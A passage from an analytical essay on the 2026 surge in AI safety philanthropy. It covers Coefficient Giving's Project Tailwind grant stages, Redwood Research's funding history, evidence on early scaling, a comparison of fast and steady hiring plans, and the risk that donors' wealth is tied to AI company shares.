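The estimate for Longview is twice the rise in the total on its website, from $89M at the end of 2025 to $266M in June. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130M in grants by the summer and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, so the $250M estimate for AI safety is little more than a guess. If all three figures are right, these funders will give about four times as much as they did in 2025, though some of the money may be counted twice.

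Coefficient Giving gave just over $1 billion in 2025. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the funder was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. It expects to keep growing, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that he wants to prepare for "even larger growth in 2027 and 2028".

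Some of the new money is for organisations that don't exist yet. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in the autumn of 2026, is a call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2M | 9–18 months | Develop an idea and build a team |
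| Seed | $2M to $20M | 18–36 months | Launch and grow an organisation |
| Scale | $20M to over $200M | Not stated | Set up a large organisation or expand a proven one |

Funding can rise very sharply from one stage to the next. A founder who gets a pre-seed grant of $2M for 18 months has about $1.3M a year, enough for five people at $250,000 each. A seed grant of $20M for the next 18 months would pay for 53 people at the same rate. Founders don't have to finish the pre-seed period before they ask for more, and Coefficient Giving suggests that some might apply for seed money within three months.

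Three months isn't long enough to learn much about a research idea, though it may be enough to see whether a founder can attract good people. The offer also has an advantage over ordinary renewals, because a founder who can return for more money at any time has less reason to ask for $20M at the start.

New groups are already planning to grow at this speed. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding, aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and reach 30 to 100 by that September, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If each mathematician costs $250,000 a year, its annual payroll could rise from $2.5M to $25M in nine months.

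The largest increase may come from people who own shares in AI companies. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, charities would get about $37 billion, which Berger rounds to $40 billion. These figures come from a model and cover all charitable causes, so alignment groups may receive only a small part of the money.

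Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its staff can't yet sell most of their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to 365. Much of what the staff donate may therefore not reach charities until mid-2027 or later, and it is too early to know how much they will give to alignment.

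### Redwood Research's funding

Redwood Research is a useful case because Open Philanthropy has funded its growth at very different speeds. In 2021, when Redwood was new, Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants totalling $9.42M, an average of about $2.4M each. The following year, it recommended another $10.7M of general support over 18 months, or about $7.1M a year.

That was a lot of money for a young research group, and critics at the time questioned whether Redwood had enough senior staff to justify it. They pointed out that few of its researchers had long experience in machine learning and the most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also paid for space in Constellation, an office that Redwood ran, so Redwood could have lost rental income as well as grants if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn.

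The grant records don't show how many people Redwood hired or let go in those years, so they aren't enough to tell whether it grew too fast.

Smith reports that Redwood received $36M from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but doesn't give the length of the grant or say whether it is general support. The $70M over two years that Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 may include this money. The $70M alone gives Redwood about $35M a year from one funder, roughly five times the annual rate of the 2022 grant.

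Redwood now has a track record, so the larger sum is easier to defend than the early grants were, but it would also be much harder to replace. The SFF gave about $35M to all its grantees combined in 2025, so no ordinary grant from another funder would keep Redwood at its present size if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it. The risk depends on how Redwood spends the money. It could cut a large computing budget within weeks, but reducing a large payroll would take much longer and do more damage.

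### What start-ups can teach nonprofits

Some of the best-known evidence on expanding early comes from companies. In *When Do Startups Scale?*, Saerom Lee and J. Daniel Kim used job advertisements to find out when young American companies first tried to hire managers and sales staff, which they treated as the start of scaling. Companies that began scaling within a year of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail than those that waited. If 30 out of 100 companies that waited failed, 36 to 42 out of 100 that scaled early would fail.

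This doesn't prove that early hiring caused the failures. Overconfident founders may hire too soon and also make other mistakes. Or a company may hire early because a strong rival has appeared, in which case it might have failed anyway.

A company that has hired too many people can see that its sales aren't keeping up. Coefficient Giving warns founders that a nonprofit has no "increasing revenue" to show whether its work is succeeding, so an alignment group that hired too many people could take longer to notice.

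A company fails when customers won't pay, but a nonprofit can stay open as long as its funder is satisfied. An alignment group that grows too fast might therefore survive for years with 40 people doing work that 15 could have done better, and a study that measured failure by closures would count the group as a success.

However, the early hires that Lee and Kim counted were managers and sales staff, who are of little use to a company without a good product. A new alignment researcher can help find out whether an idea works. The study is a good reason for new groups to test their ideas before they build a large organisation, but I wouldn't apply its 20% to 40% figure to them.

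There is less evidence from nonprofits. In the survey of the Ford Foundation's BUILD grantees, 30% complained of growth they couldn't sustain after the grant. Those groups had five years of support, while some of the largest alignment grants last two years.

### Growing quickly or in stages

The argument for expanding fast is that growing slowly also has risks. Resolution, the alignment organisation with the $160M grant, thinks superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, and argues that the companies building it have more resources and faster feedback than academics and small nonprofits. If that's right, an alignment group that spends three years growing carefully could finish expanding just as its research stops mattering.

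Building capacity also takes time, which is a reason to start early. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) makes this argument about global health, where Coefficient Giving is bringing spending forward partly so that charities can hire and expand before larger sums arrive. The argument applies to alignment if funding keeps rising. A group that has already trained its managers can use a bigger grant well and is less likely to have its funding cut at the next renewal.

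But a rise in total funding doesn't guarantee any one group a larger renewal. Project Tailwind is designed to create new organisations, which will compete with existing ones for the next round of grants.

To see how the pace of hiring affects output, suppose the group in the first example knew in advance that its grant would be renewed at $5M a year. It would have $30M to spend over four years, from the $20M grant and two years of renewal. It could employ 40 people for two years and then 20 for the next two, or 30 people throughout. Both plans pay for 120 person-years of work. But suppose each new person gets half as much done in their first year, and each person laid off receives three months' pay. The table shows how much useful work the group would get from each plan after these losses.

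| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed, fast plan | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | |
| People employed, steady plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| Years of useful work, fast plan | 25 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| Years of useful work, steady plan | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 110 |

The steady plan produces 10% more work, but the fast plan produces more of it early. If there is a 20% chance each year that further research stops being useful, the steady plan is still ahead by about 2%. The fast plan produces more useful work over these four years if the chance is above roughly 25%. The two plans are closer than I expected, mainly because the fast group gets so much done in its second year.

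The harder problem is that the group can't predict its renewal. If the funder offers $10M a year, the fast group keeps all 40 people and has lost nothing by growing quickly. If the funder offers nothing, the fast group has no money left, while the steady group has $5M, enough for eight months. The funder usually knows more than the group about its own future budget, so it could help a great deal by giving a likely range for the renewal when it makes the first grant.

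The calculation also includes only one group's output. Chen, the founder of Manifund, argues that when money is plentiful, organisations, projects, people and good ideas are scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page likewise calls top talent "the bottleneck". If 15 of the group's 30 new staff come from other alignment groups, the field gains only 15 people, and the other groups must recruit replacements. Fast expansion is more valuable when it brings in people from outside the field, as the mathematics institute hopes to do.

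*What should we do about all this AI money?*, from the magazine Asterisk, says the new money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. If so, a funder that insists on spending it at once may just raise salaries.

Funding growth in tranches is a compromise in which the funder commits enough for a smaller organisation and promises more if the group shows it can use the money. Resolution's grant works this way, with $52M, about a third of the total, tied to hiring and computing needs.

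If Coefficient Giving had made the $52M depend on research results, Resolution would have had a reason to choose low-risk projects, as in Manso's model. A condition on hiring avoids this and stops the funder from paying for people the group can't find. But it gives the group a reason to hire, and it doesn't test whether the new people are doing good work. It also does little about the renewal, because if Resolution earns the whole $160M and spends it faster, it will need a larger grant next time to avoid cuts.

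A better condition for the 40-person example might be that the group has trained enough research leads and can describe work that its existing staff are too few to do. Each time the group met this condition, the funder could release money for ten more people. If each decision took as long as an ordinary grant, the group would be delayed by a few months at each step, so tranches work best when someone at the funder can approve the next one quickly.

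A group can also grow through a series of separate grants. Timaeus, a technical alignment group, started with $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. It later won larger grants, including one of more than $1.5M from Open Philanthropy, and eventually merged with Resolution. Each later funder could look at what Timaeus had done with less money. Manifund chose this success for an appeal for donations, so the example shows that small first grants can work but not how often they do.

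A group can also expand in a way that is easy to reverse. Suppose the group in the example grows to 20 people, at $5M a year, and spends the other $5M a year on computing. If its grant is then renewed at $5M, the group has to give up most of the computing but can keep everyone. It would lose some experiments, and some researchers might leave as a result. Still, it can rent processors again within days, while replacing 20 people could take years.

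### When many funders depend on AI companies

A group that grows sensibly and has several funders can still lose much of its income at once if those funders hold the same kind of shares. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The collapse of one company, FTX, had a similar effect on a smaller scale when it wiped out a funder.

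A fall in AI company share prices would affect some funders more than others. The OpenAI Foundation depends most directly on one company, since its wealth is mainly a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, worth roughly $130 billion after the company's restructuring in 2025. But it plans to spend so little of this each year that it could maintain its current grants even if the stake lost half its value. Anthropic staff are less able to absorb a fall. Company shares are probably most of what many of them own, so they may give less if the price drops.

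Coefficient Giving's main donors are more diversified. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, when Moskovitz was personally worth $11 billion and the couple's foundation held about $10 billion more. The stake was equal to about 2% of that total. It has presumably grown since, but a fall in Anthropic's shares alone wouldn't stop their giving. A broader fall in technology shares could, as Open Philanthropy's pause in 2022 showed.

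Suppose an alignment group gets $10M a year, half from donors whose wealth is all in AI shares and half from a foundation with 20% of its money in them. All of them give away a fixed share of their wealth each year. If AI shares halve, the donors give $2.5M less and the foundation gives $0.5M less, so the group loses 30% of its income. If the rest of the foundation's investments also fall by 30%, it gives another $1.2M less and the loss rises to 42%. Because its funders' wealth can fall at the same time, a group with ten funders might need as large a reserve as a group with far fewer.

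The value of these assets is very uncertain. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The Tech Portal cites one analyst who valued the shares at $92 and another who expected $155 within two years. A donor with a million shares could reasonably plan to give away either $92 million or $155 million.

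A multi-year pledge doesn't remove this risk. Suppose an Anthropic employee promises a group a fixed $1M a year for three years and plans to sell shares to pay for it. At $97 a share, the employee has to sell about 10,300 shares a year. If the price halves, they have to sell about 20,600, and they may not be able to pay if they have already spent or given away the rest of their wealth.

If the donor pledges the shares themselves, the charity bears the whole risk. Coefficient Giving has made a similar pledge to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Such a pledge could be worth a great deal, but an alignment group shouldn't rely on it when signing employment contracts.

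If AI shares fell because progress in AI had slowed, alignment research would be less urgent, so slower growth in the field would matter less. But if AI kept improving and shares fell because interest rates rose or competition cut profits, groups would lose money when they needed it most.

Donors can fix part of the problem by selling shares when they make a pledge and setting the cash aside. Many Anthropic shareholders can't do that until their 180-day lockup ends. Until then, a group could use these donors' gifts for computing and fixed-term projects, and hire permanent staff only with money it has already received.
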